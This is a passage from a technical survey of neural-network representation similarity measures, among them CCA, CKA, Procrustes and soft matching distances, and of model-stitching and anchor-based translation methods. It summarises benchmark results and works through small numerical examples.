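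They found evidence for a small useful subspace in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a layer of 512 units, projecting the activations onto the 25 leading SVCCA directions left the accuracy nearly unchanged. They also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that layers near the input settle first. They therefore proposed saving computation by freezing the lower layers early in training.

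Morcos and colleagues proposed *projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) in 2018. It keeps all the canonical directions but replaces the plain average of their correlations with a weighted one. Each direction's weight is the sum of the absolute inner products between it and the responses of the individual units, so directions that account for more of the activity get more weight. The absolute values make the weights depend slightly on the choice of coordinates, so even a rotation can slightly change the PWCCA score.

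### Ignoring only rotation and scale

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a similarity score should ignore rotations and overall scale but no other linear change. Their main reason is that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance, so stretching some directions of the activations more than others would change how a network trains on them. Rotating the activations would not, at least if the initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in all directions, such as independent Gaussian values. Kornblith and colleagues also found that two networks trained from different random starting values had similar large principal components. A score that ignores stretching discards this similarity, and it cannot distinguish networks that match only in their strongest directions from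 networks that match only in their weakest.

A score that is invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of individual units is invariant to every invertible linear map, because any such map factors into a rotation, a rescaling of individual coordinates and another rotation. Such a score also becomes useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

Their own score is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. It starts from the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the inner products between all pairs of inputs in each network, and computes the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long vector. For centred data this equals

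linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

with the Frobenius norm throughout. The score runs from 0 to 1. The name refers to kernels, other functions that measure the similarity of two inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues found that a common non-linear kernel gave much the same results as the inner product. Like orthogonal Procrustes, the linear version has a past in psychology and statistics. It is equivalent to a coefficient that Ledyard Tucker proposed in 1951 for comparing factor analyses, and to the RV coefficient of 1976.

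For the *Procrustes distance* d, one first divides each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm. With s₁, s₂, … for the singular values of XᵀY, the squared residual is then

d² = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the *Procrustes similarity*. It is 1 if the two layers differ only by an orthogonal map and 0 if no unit in one correlates with any unit in the other, so d ranges from 0 to √2. The formula also works for layers of different widths without padding either matrix with zeros.

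| Score | Computed from | Changes of coordinates that it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Sum of the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y | Any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | The same, after dropping weak directions | Invertible linear maps that leave the kept directions the same |
| Linear CKA | Sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY | Orthogonal maps, overall scale |
| Procrustes distance | Sum of the singular values of XᵀY | Orthogonal maps, overall scale |

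All four scores use centred data, so they also ignore a shift of the whole space. Mean CCA is the Procrustes similarity of the whitened layers. Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance ignore the same changes of coordinates, and both use the singular values of XᵀY, but CKA squares them. Kornblith and colleagues note this relation in an appendix, where they derive the Procrustes solution, but they do not include it in their experiments.

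### How squaring changes the result

An invented example shows how much the squares matter. Suppose a layer has eleven uncorrelated directions, one with variance 10 and ten with variance 1. The strong direction holds half of the total variance of 20. A second layer has the same strong direction, but its other ten are unrelated noise of the same variance. The scores below are calculated from the formulas, assuming enough inputs that chance correlations between unrelated directions vanish.

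Per input, XᵀY then has the single non-zero singular value 10, and XᵀX and YᵀY have the diagonal entries 10, 1, 1, and so on. This gives

- linear CKA = 10² / (10² + 10 × 1²) = 100/110 ≈ 0.91
- Procrustes similarity = 10 / (10 + 10 × 1) = 0.50
- mean CCA = (1 + 10 × 0) / 11 ≈ 0.09

If the noise replaces the strong direction and the ten weak ones stay the same, the scores of CKA and CCA change places.

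| Score | Strong direction shared | Ten weak directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean CCA | 0.09 | 0.91 |

CKA gives the strong direction a weight of 100 and each weak one a weight of 1, while CCA weights all eleven equally. The Procrustes similarity weights them by variance, so in this example it equals the share of variance that the two layers have in common. Which weighting is right depends on what the weak directions contain. If they are noise, the CKA score of 0.91 is a fair description of the two layers. If the network uses them to tell rare cases apart, that score misses a large difference.

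Real layers are often even more uneven than this. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different starting values and found that their last hidden layers shared about ten of 64 dimensions, matching the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

### Which layer corresponds to which

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that does not require knowing the true distance between layers. If two networks differ only in their random starting values, the layer most similar to layer 5 of one should be layer 5 of the other. They trained ten small ten-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each similarity score was highest for the corresponding layer.

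| Score | Corresponding layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

The scores based on CCA were no better than chance, which is about one in ten. Changing the cut-off for SVCCA did not help. The scores differed much less for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, where every score identified the corresponding layer more often than chance.

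CKA also helped to diagnose a version of the classifier with eight times as many layers. More than half of its layers had activations very similar to those of the last one, and simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Results like these made CKA popular, and a 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, still lists it among the most widely used measures.

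The layer-matching test requires only that a score be insensitive to random starting values. A score could pass it by measuring only a few dominant directions, which is roughly what CKA does.

### The benchmark of Ding, Denain and Steinhardt

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a good similarity measure should ignore changes that do not affect what a network can do and react to changes that do. They compared linear CKA, three scores based on CCA, and the squared Procrustes distance. In the main paper, they used PWCCA to represent the CCA scores because it did far better than the other two CCA scores.

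They began with two informal tests on a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with 12 hidden layers of 768 units. The first compared models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. The Procrustes distance was less precise and separated layers only when they were four or five apart.

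The other test deleted the principal components of a layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, Ding and colleagues measured the distance between the altered layer and the original. They called a change detectable when this distance exceeded the distance between two models with different seeds. To measure the effect of the deletions, they trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. The probe predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and on the intact last layer it was right 80% of the time.

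| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Accuracy of the probe by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50%, so CKA detected the damage only after the layer had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. CKA is similarly insensitive in the example with eleven directions, where deleting all ten weak directions removes half the variance but leaves CKA at 0.95, while the Procrustes similarity falls to 0.71.

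#### From intuition to rank correlations

These tests assume that random seeds do not matter, which is only partly true. For their main benchmark, Ding and colleagues replaced this assumption with measurements. They collected a set of representations, measured some ability f for each, such as probe accuracy, and took the representation with the highest f as the reference A. For every other representation B, they computed the distance d(A, B) and the gap in ability |f(A) − f(B)|. A distance measure scores well if the distances and gaps rank the representations in the same order. They measured this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

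The benchmark has 30,480 examples in nine subtasks. Four of the subtasks concern how whole models behave on data unlike their training data, although the distances come from activations on ordinary data. All the language models in these four were further trained, or *fine-tuned*, on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

| What varies | Ability measured | Examples | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
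|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 120 | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT seed and layer | Probe: film reviews | 120 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 700 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, pairs with misleading word overlap | 1,200 | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 800 | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
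| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 800 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image classifier seed and layer | Probe: photographs in 100 classes | 70 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image classifier seed and layer | Probe: house numbers | 70 | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Image classifier seed | Photographs with 19 kinds of distortion | 26,600 | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA has no scores for images because those layers have more dimensions than there are inputs. The figures for distorted photographs come from the appendix because the paper's summary table swaps two of them.

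The Procrustes distance came first in only one of the six language subtasks but second in the other five, while CKA and PWCCA each came first in some and fell behind in others. Procrustes was therefore more consistent, but its average score over the language subtasks was only slightly higher, at 0.580 compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. There is no clear winner on the images, because CKA leads on both probes by Spearman's rank correlation and Procrustes leads on both by Kendall's.

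Most of Procrustes's average lead over CKA comes from the component-deletion subtask and HANS. The deletion subtask always removes the smallest components first, and CKA is by construction worst at detecting that kind of change. HANS gives more independent evidence. Its 100 models start from the same pretrained BERT and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. They do about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on HANS ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed from ordinary sentences predicted these differences moderately well, so some of the variation between seeds, which the informal test had treated as noise, affects behaviour.

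Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models 2,000 times to see whether the three measures differed reliably on HANS, and concluded that they did for most layers. But their intervals show a clear advantage for Procrustes over CKA only in layers 8 to 12. The advantage is uncertain in the first seven layers, and CKA scored slightly higher in layers 6 and 7. In the last layer, CKA fell to 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning for a task with three possible answers concentrates the variance of the last layers in a few directions, which then dominate CKA.

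No measure was of much use on the other three subtasks about unusual data. Correlations were close to zero on the distorted photographs, which supply 87% of all the examples in the benchmark. Ding and colleagues offer these subtasks as a challenge for future measures.

One explanation for the steadiness of Procrustes uses a simplified case in which both layers have the same singular vectors but different singular values. The squared Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between the singular values. All scores based on CCA give a distance of zero, however different the values are. CKA depends on fourth-order terms in the singular values, so directions with small or medium-sized values hardly affect it.

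*ReSi*, a larger benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues (2024), extended this kind of test to vision, language and graph networks. Some of its six tests compare the measures with differences in the models' accuracy or output. Others use groups of models that were deliberately made different, for example by training some of them on randomly altered labels. No measure did best in all domains, so the consistency that Ding and colleagues found for Procrustes does not establish a general ranking.

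### The triangle inequality

Studies that compare hundreds of networks usually group similar ones into clusters or draw them on a map, so the scores they use should behave like distances. In particular, the scores should satisfy the *triangle inequality*, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), which means that if network A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

The squared Procrustes distance that Ding and colleagues used violates the triangle inequality. Three networks could have one unit each, with responses over the inputs that, written as vectors of length 1, lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The squared distance is then 2 − 2 cos 30° ≈ 0.27 between neighbours but 2 − 2 cos 60° = 1 between the outer two, which is more than 0.27 + 0.27. Without the square, the distances are about 0.52, 0.52 and 1, and the inequality holds. Squaring did not affect the benchmark results,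 because the benchmark uses only the order of the distances.

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, proved that the unsquared Procrustes distance always satisfies the inequality. Let Q₁ be the best map from Y to X, and Q₂ the best map from Z to Y. Then

d(X, Z) ≤ ‖X − ZQ₂Q₁‖ ≤ ‖X − YQ₁‖ + ‖YQ₁ − ZQ₂Q₁‖ = d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z)

The product Q₂Q₁ is orthogonal, so the best orthogonal map from Z to X fits at least as well, which gives the inequality on the left. The middle inequality is the ordinary triangle inequality for matrices. The equality holds because multiplying by Q₁ changes no lengths. The argument works for any family of length-preserving maps that contains all products and inverses of its members, such as rotations without reflections, or permutations. It fails for general linear maps, which can shrink the distances between points.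 Linear regression is not even symmetric, since predicting X from Y and predicting Y from X give different scores.

Williams and colleagues also define an angular version,

θ = arccos(s₁ + s₂ + …)

where X and Y again have Frobenius norm 1. Each normalised layer is a point on a sphere, and θ is the length of the shortest arc between X and any rotated copy of Y. In the example with one unit, the angles are 30, 30 and 60 degrees. In the example with eleven directions, the Procrustes similarity of 0.50 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

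Williams and colleagues include CCA in the same construction by partially whitening each layer before the fit, with a constant α that runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the layer keeps its variances and the result is the Procrustes angle. At α = 0 the whitening is complete and θ is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. At α = 0.5, the layers that share only their strong direction have a similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.50 for Procrustes and 0.09 for CCA.

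They checked whether violations occur in practice using two collections, the responses of neurons in 48 regions of the mouse brain to 1,600 frames of a film and the activations of 2,000 image classifiers with different designs. They computed one minus the similarity, which is half the squared distance. Among the brain regions, 17 of 1,128 pairs took part in at least one violation. Among the first layers of the classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs did. The correction also changed the tree that a clustering method built from the brain data, and the trees with and without it were about 85% similar.

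A proper distance makes it possible to place the networks as points in an ordinary Euclidean space and apply standard statistical tools. About 20 dimensions were enough to reproduce 95% of the distances to within about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the classifiers. Williams and colleagues predicted a classifier's accuracy moderately well from these points, even when they used only its first layer, which has the same design in every network.

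A convolutional layer in an image network produces a small grid of responses for each of its filters, or channels, so comparing two such layers requires deciding what the rotation may mix. If every grid position of every channel is a separate unit, the rotation can mix positions, and a layer that scrambles the image counts as identical to one that does not. Williams and colleagues instead treated each grid position as an additional input and let the rotation mix only channels. Their distance also converged with fewer images, because a smaller rotation has fewer numbers to fit.

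### The objection from single neurons

All these scores treat a layer as a cloud of points and ignore the axes. Khosla and Williams (2023) object in *Soft Matching Distance* that the axes may matter. Each axis is the response of one neuron, and neuroscientists have long described neurons by their *tuning*, the pattern of inputs they respond to. Some cells in the visual cortex of cats, for instance, respond to edges of one orientation. Many sets of tuning curves produce the same cloud of points up to rotation, so a score that ignores rotations cannot show whether two networks have similar neurons. In addition, the only exact symmetry of many hidden layers is relabelling their units.

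Suppose a layer has two units, one of which responds only to brightness and the other only to size. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives a layer in which each unit responds to a mixture of both. The Procrustes distance between the two layers is zero. But if brightness and size are independent and have equal variance, each unit has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match in the other layer.

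To measure this difference, one can restrict the fit to permutations, so that every unit in X pairs with exactly one unit in Y. This *one-to-one matching distance* obeys the triangle inequality, but it needs layers of the same width. Khosla and Williams removed that condition by allowing a unit to divide its match among several others. Let xᵢ be the column of X with the responses of unit i to all inputs, and yⱼ the corresponding column of Y. The *soft matching distance* is the square root of the smallest value of

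Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

over all tables P of non-negative weights in which every row adds up to 1/p₁ and every column to 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the widths of the layers. This is an optimal transport problem, like the ones that matched words across languages, but it matches units, for which no one has a list of true pairs. For layers of equal width p, the best P is a permutation apart from a constant factor, and the result is the one-to-one distance divided by √p.

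Khosla and Williams report that single-unit tuning agrees between networks more than chance would produce, both in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla's *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025) extended the comparison to dozens of vision models, aligning layers with linear regression, an orthogonal map and soft matching. The orthogonal map did nearly as well as regression, although regression has far more freedom. Soft matching scored lower but clearly above chance. In these models, a rotation therefore captures most of what any linear map could match, and the directions of individual units are also partly reproducible, which rotation-invariant scores do not detect.

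Kapoor and colleagues also followed the models through training. Most of the final alignment appeared within the first pass through the data, long before accuracy stopped rising. They attribute this alignment largely to the shared images and network designs, and less to the solutions the networks learn. A small Procrustes distance between two trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they solve the task in the same way.

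### What a small distance implies for linear decoding

One can also judge the scores by what they guarantee about the information in a layer. Suppose a researcher wants to read some property of the inputs from the activations, and writes it as a column z of n numbers, such as 1 for images of animals and −1 for the rest. A very simple linear readout gives each unit a weight equal to the inner product of its responses with z, so the weights are Xᵀz and the output is XXᵀz. Now let the entries of z be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The average inner product between the output from X and the output from Y is

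tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖²

which is the numerator of linear CKA. If one fits the weights by least squares instead, the outputs are Q_XQ_Xᵀz and Q_YQ_Yᵀz, and the average inner product is the sum of the squared canonical correlations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams showed this link in 2024, in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. On their account, CKA and CCA both measure how well linear readouts from two layers agree on average over many possible tasks, and they differ in how strongly they restrain the readout from using weak directions.

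Boix-Adserà and co-workers introduced the *GULP* distance in 2022. It is the largest gap, rather than the average, between the predictions of two regularised linear regressions, one fitted to each layer, over all targets of limited size. Rotating either layer doesn't change the distance, which also satisfies the triangle inequality.

The Procrustes distance is not an average of this kind, but it limits how much the readouts can differ. Let Y′ be Y after the best rotation onto X, with both layers normalised. Since Y′Y′ᵀ = YYᵀ,

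XXᵀ − YYᵀ = ½[(X − Y′)(X + Y′)ᵀ + (X + Y′)(X − Y′)ᵀ]

The norm of the right-hand side is at most ‖X − Y′‖ · ‖X + Y′‖, and ‖X + Y′‖ is at most 2. The typical difference between the two simple readouts, ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖, is therefore at most 2d, where d is the Procrustes distance. If d is small, the readouts from the two layers are close for almost any property one might want to decode.

The converse is much weaker. For embedding models, Maystre and colleagues give the bound d² ≤ √(2p) · ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖, where p is the number of dimensions, so in wide layers d can be large even when the readouts hardly differ. Harvey and co-workers found that a useful converse holds only if most of the variance lies in a few directions. The layers that share one strong direction out of eleven have a Procrustes distance of 1, not far from the maximum of 1.41, but their simple readouts typically differ by 0.22, compared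 with a typical output size of 0.52.

These guarantees apply to readouts that a researcher fits from outside the network. They do not establish whether the later layers of one network could work with the activations of another, which researchers test by connecting the two networks directly.

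## Carrying activations from one model into another, 2015–2025

*Model stitching* connects two trained networks directly, by joining the first layers of one to the last layers of the other. One runs model A, the *sender*, on an input x up to some layer i and passes the activations f(x) through a simple map s. The result replaces the activations of layer j in model B, the *receiver*, whose remaining layers h finish the computation. The stitched network computes

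h(s(f(x)))

Both models stay frozen, so only s can change. The *stitching penalty* is the loss or error rate of the stitched network minus that of B alone. The map is needed because copying activations directly fails even if the two networks differ only in the order of their units.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 with image classifiers. Their map mixes a layer's channels in the same way at every grid position, and later studies of image networks mostly kept this design. The joined networks often came close to the accuracy of the originals. For early layers, this was true even when the two networks had learned different tasks, as when they joined early layers of a network trained to recognise places to AlexNet, an image classifier.

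The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested for this by using a randomly initialized network as the sender. The stitching penalty was high, especially at late layers, so their linear map did not make up for the sender's lack of training. Retraining all of the receiver's later layers instead of fitting a simple map could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

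### Networks that can use each other's layers

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights, then stitched them at many layers. Stitching raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. They conjecture that nearly all networks produced by the same training procedure can be stitched together with little added error, a property they call *stitching connectivity*.

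Networks trained in quite different ways could also be stitched together. Some had learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, with labels used only to train a final linear classifier. Stitching these to a network trained on labels throughout lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by no more than 3 points, while CKA between the same layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

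Part of this disagreement comes from activations that the later layers do not use. Appending 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a layer lowers CKA and increases the Procrustes distance, but a stitching map can drop the noise. Stitching therefore measures only what matters for the chosen task, so a different task could give a different result.

Stitching is also asymmetric, so it can show which of two representations is better for the receiver. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a classifier trained on 10,000 images with those of one trained on 25,000, its accuracy improved with no change to its later layers. Early layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. The middle layers depended most on the amount of data. When Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained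 the rest on the full set, accuracy came within 2 points of that of a fully trained network.

### Matching the activations or the task

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of fitting the map, layer by layer. *Direct matching* uses only the two sets of activations, so the receiver's later layers are not used until the test. It minimises ‖XM − Y‖², where M can be any matrix (least squares) or only an orthogonal one (Procrustes). *Task-loss matching* runs the whole stitched network, computes the loss at its output, and adjusts the map by gradient descent. Csiszárik and colleagues trained the map to reproduce the receiver's outputs, and found much the same results with the true labels.

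On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, task-loss matching preserved nearly all the accuracy at most layers, and kept 80% of it at the worst position, after the first convolution. Least squares did fairly well in the first and middle blocks, but its accuracy collapsed at several other layers. In a simpler ten-layer network, least squares worked at almost every layer. Procrustes was as accurate as least squares on the later layers, so allowing the map to stretch and shear did not improve accuracy there.

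They also reported exact figures for Inception V1, a larger network trained to recognise 40 yes-or-no attributes in photographs of celebrities. Always guessing the more common answer gives 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy, so the published percentages all look high. The table below rescales them so that 0 is the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer and 100 is the receiver's own accuracy.

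| Layer | Sender trained on faces, least squares | Sender trained on faces, task loss | Sender trained on ImageNet, least squares | Sender trained on ImageNet, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a (early) | 96 | 99 | 82 | 98 |
| 4d (middle) | 90 | 99 | 47 | 87 |
| 5b (late) | 99 | 101 | 64 | 76 |

When both networks were trained on the same faces, least-squares matching worked almost as well as task-loss matching. When the sender was trained on ordinary photographs, least-squares matching recovered less than half of the possible gain at layer 4d, while task-loss matching recovered 87%.

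Least squares can fail because it favours directions with high variance, whether or not the later layers need them. Suppose a layer has a brightness direction with variance 100, which the receiver's later layers do not use, and a shape direction with variance 1, which decides the class. If the map can carry only one direction, least squares keeps brightness, which reproduces 99% of the variance but reduces the classifier to chance accuracy. Task-loss matching keeps shape and loses no accuracy, although it reproduces only 1% of the variance. Csiszárik and colleagues tested real networks with maps limited to 4, 8 or 16 directions, and task-loss matching clearly outperformed least squares at each limit.

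The ten-layer network then replaces negative activations with zero, so errors among negative values often have no effect, but least squares still counts them in full. Giving more weight to large activations considerably improved direct matching in that network.

A stitched network can perform well without similar activations. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to preserve accuracy while lowering CKA. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas it averaged 0.92 between two separately trained ResNets after stitching.

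### Stitches that work for the wrong reason

Task-loss matching only has to produce the right output, so it can succeed between layers that do different things. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets reached high accuracy when the sender's layer came later than the receiver's, even if the two were far apart. They suspected that the map found activations that differ from the receiver's usual ones but lead to similar results.

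*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that when layers within a single network were stitched by task-loss matching, some appeared more similar to a different layer than to themselves. The paper attributes this to training on the task loss, which creates activations outside the range that the receiver's layers normally handle. Direct matching did not have these problems, and the paper recommends it for measuring similarity.

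But direct matching can be too strict, as the failures on ResNet-20 show. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that it is too strict because it ignores which directions the later layers use, and that task-loss matching is too forgiving. Its compromise is to train the stitched network to match the receiver's activations at every layer from the stitch to the last layer before the output. A map that produces the right answer through activations unlike the receiver's then has a high loss.

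Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, raise the more basic objection that two models can be compatible even though they use different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. One network learned to recognise digits on backgrounds of random colour, so colour could not help it. Another learned to recognise the background colour behind random digits. They used the colour network as the sender and the digit network as the receiver, and trained the map on images in which colour and digit always agreed. At all five positions they tested, the stitched network was more accurate on such images than the digit network alone.

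The colour network might still have carried some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits, then trained and tested the map on the patches. The receiver had 99.0% accuracy on digits, and the stitched network had 100% on colours at every position. They also replaced the sender with artificial data, made from ten random vectors, one per class, and 6,000 noisy copies of each. This data also stitched into the digit network. They obtained similar results with larger datasets, joining a model trained on ImageNet to one that recognises birdsong.

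Geometry explains why this works just before the final classifier, where each image has a single vector. If the sender's activations form ten tight clusters whose centres do not all lie in an affine subspace of fewer than nine dimensions, a linear map with a shift can send the centres to any ten points. It can therefore send the "red" cluster to where the receiver puts zeros. Success at this layer shows that the sender separates the classes, but not how it does so.

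Direct matching would avoid some of these errors, because a digit classifier has no useful activations to match for patches of colour. But when colour and digit agree on every image, both networks sort the images into the same ten groups, and a least-squares map or even a rotation might align those groups well. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that training the map on a task the receiver never learned goes beyond the usual procedure.

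*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the finding and argues that it arises because standard stitching ignores the models' *invariances*, the changes to an input that leave a model's output the same. The digit network is invariant to colour, but the colour network is not. This difference does not show up on images whose colour always matches the digit, so the paper proposes including the invariances in the stitching. On digits with mismatched colours, the stitched network would probably follow the colour and fail.

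### Translating with a few anchors

If direct matching is the safer measure, the next question is how many paired inputs it needs. The aim is often practical, such as using a classifier trained on one model's vectors with another model, without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a doctoral thesis (Maiorca, 2026), brings together fourteen methods for this kind of transfer and divides them into those that rewrite both spaces in shared coordinates and those that map one space onto the other.

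*Relative representations*, which Luca Moschella, Maiorca and co-workers published in 2023, are of the first kind. Each model describes an item by its cosines with a fixed list of anchors, using that model's own vectors for the anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_k))

Suppose the anchors in model A are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an item has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The item's relative representation, its cosine similarity to each anchor, is (0.6, 0.8). In model B, the same vectors are rotated by 90 degrees, so the anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the item is (−0.8, 0.6). Its relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8). Rotation and scale don't affect relative representations, so there is no need to fit a map between the models. A classifier trained on one model's relative representations can therefore run on another's, provided that the angles agree.

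In a second 2023 paper, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues used the anchors to estimate a map between the spaces directly, for example by orthogonal Procrustes. This method keeps the original vectors and leaves the receiving classifier unchanged.

*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a difficult case, matching photographs to their captions. The image vectors came from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and the text vectors from MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model. Neither model was trained on images and text together. Sarkar measured recall at 1 for 1,000 photographs, using images as queries and captions as candidates. In this setup, recall at 1 is the same as P@1.

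| Anchors | Procrustes (%) | Relative representations (%) | Anchors as a share of all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 10 |
| 500 | 55.5 | 26.6 | 50 |

Relative representations led with 20 and 100 anchors, but Procrustes was far ahead with 500. Sarkar argues that relative representations use a few anchors efficiently because they need no fitted transformation, while a rotation needs many anchors before it is well determined. CLIP, trained on 400 million image–text pairs, reached 79.5%.

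The last column suggests that the Procrustes scores may mostly reflect the anchors themselves. Sarkar scores all 1,000 pairs and does not describe removing the anchors from the test. A rotation that matched only its own anchors would score 2%, 10% and 50% with 20, 100 and 500 anchors, close to the reported figures. If all the anchors were in the test and matched correctly, Procrustes found 1 of the other 980 captions, 21 of the other 900 and 55 of the other 500. The last figure is 11%, well above the 0.1% expected by chance but far from 55.5%. In 384 dimensions, a rotation can fit hundreds of anchors closely even if the two spaces are unrelated. The results also come from a single random choice of anchors, so the comparison does not establish which method translates better.

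In a face recognition study, *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) fitted maps between models on 70% of the people in a dataset and tested them on the remaining 30%, averaging the results over five random splits. The figures below, for a set of frontal portraits of 500 people, give the percentage of faces whose nearest vector in the other model belonged to the same person.

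| Models | No alignment | Procrustes | Free linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to AdaFace | 0.6 | 98.5 | 97.6 |
| AdaFace to KPRPE | 0.8 | 78.0 | 83.7 |
| KPRPE to MagFace | 0.8 | 76.7 | 82.3 |

The rotation won between ArcFace and AdaFace, which share a network design, and lost in the two pairs that involve KPRPE, which has a different design. Three pairs are too few to tell whether the design explains this. The measure is also lenient, because the candidates appear to include the other model's vector for the same photograph. In a stricter test, where the system had to accept or reject pairs of images while wrongly accepting no more than 1%, the ArcFace-to-AdaFace rotation accepted 68% of the true pairs.

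These results have a security consequence. Earlier work found separately trained models incompatible, which suggested that retraining a face recognition model would make a stolen database of its vectors useless. Rubab and colleagues argue that an attacker with matching images from both systems could estimate the map between the old and new models and keep using the stolen vectors.

Maystre and colleagues retrained a film recommender on moving six-month windows. They trained classifiers to predict a film's genres from one version of its vector, then ran them on later versions. Rotating the later vectors back to the first version preserved more of the accuracy than an unconstrained linear map did. Methods that changed the training to keep the versions aligned did better than both, and better than classifiers retrained on the new vectors, so their advantage came partly from better vectors and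 not only from better alignment.

#### Carrying a direction across

Researchers can change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed *steering vector* to the activations of a hidden layer. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into many features, each with one vector for detecting it and another for reconstructing the activations. In principle, a map between two models can translate both steering vectors and feature vectors.

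If xM + b is the translation of x, adding v in the sender corresponds to adding vM in the receiver, and the shift b drops out. A vector w that detects a feature does so through the inner product x · w, and preserving that value requires using w(M⁻¹)ᵀ in the receiver. For a general linear map these two rules differ, and the second amplifies directions that M shrinks almost to zero. If M is a rotation Q, then (Q⁻¹)ᵀ equals Q, so the same matrix translates both kinds of vector.

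A separate test is needed to show whether the translated vector has the same effect. A steering vector may lie in a direction where ordinary activations barely vary. The anchors then hardly constrain the map in that direction, so the map can be inaccurate there even if the residual is small.

### When a rotation should be enough

The bound that Maystre and colleagues proved, which limits the residual when the inner products of two models nearly agree, gives a sufficient condition. The proof works with matrices that depend only on the inner products. Let R_X be the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is XXᵀ, and define R_Y in the same way. For the best rotation Q, the argument is essentially

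‖XQ − Y‖² ≤ ‖R_X − R_Y‖² ≤ σ₁ + σ₂ + … ≤ √(2d) · ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of XXᵀ − YYᵀ.

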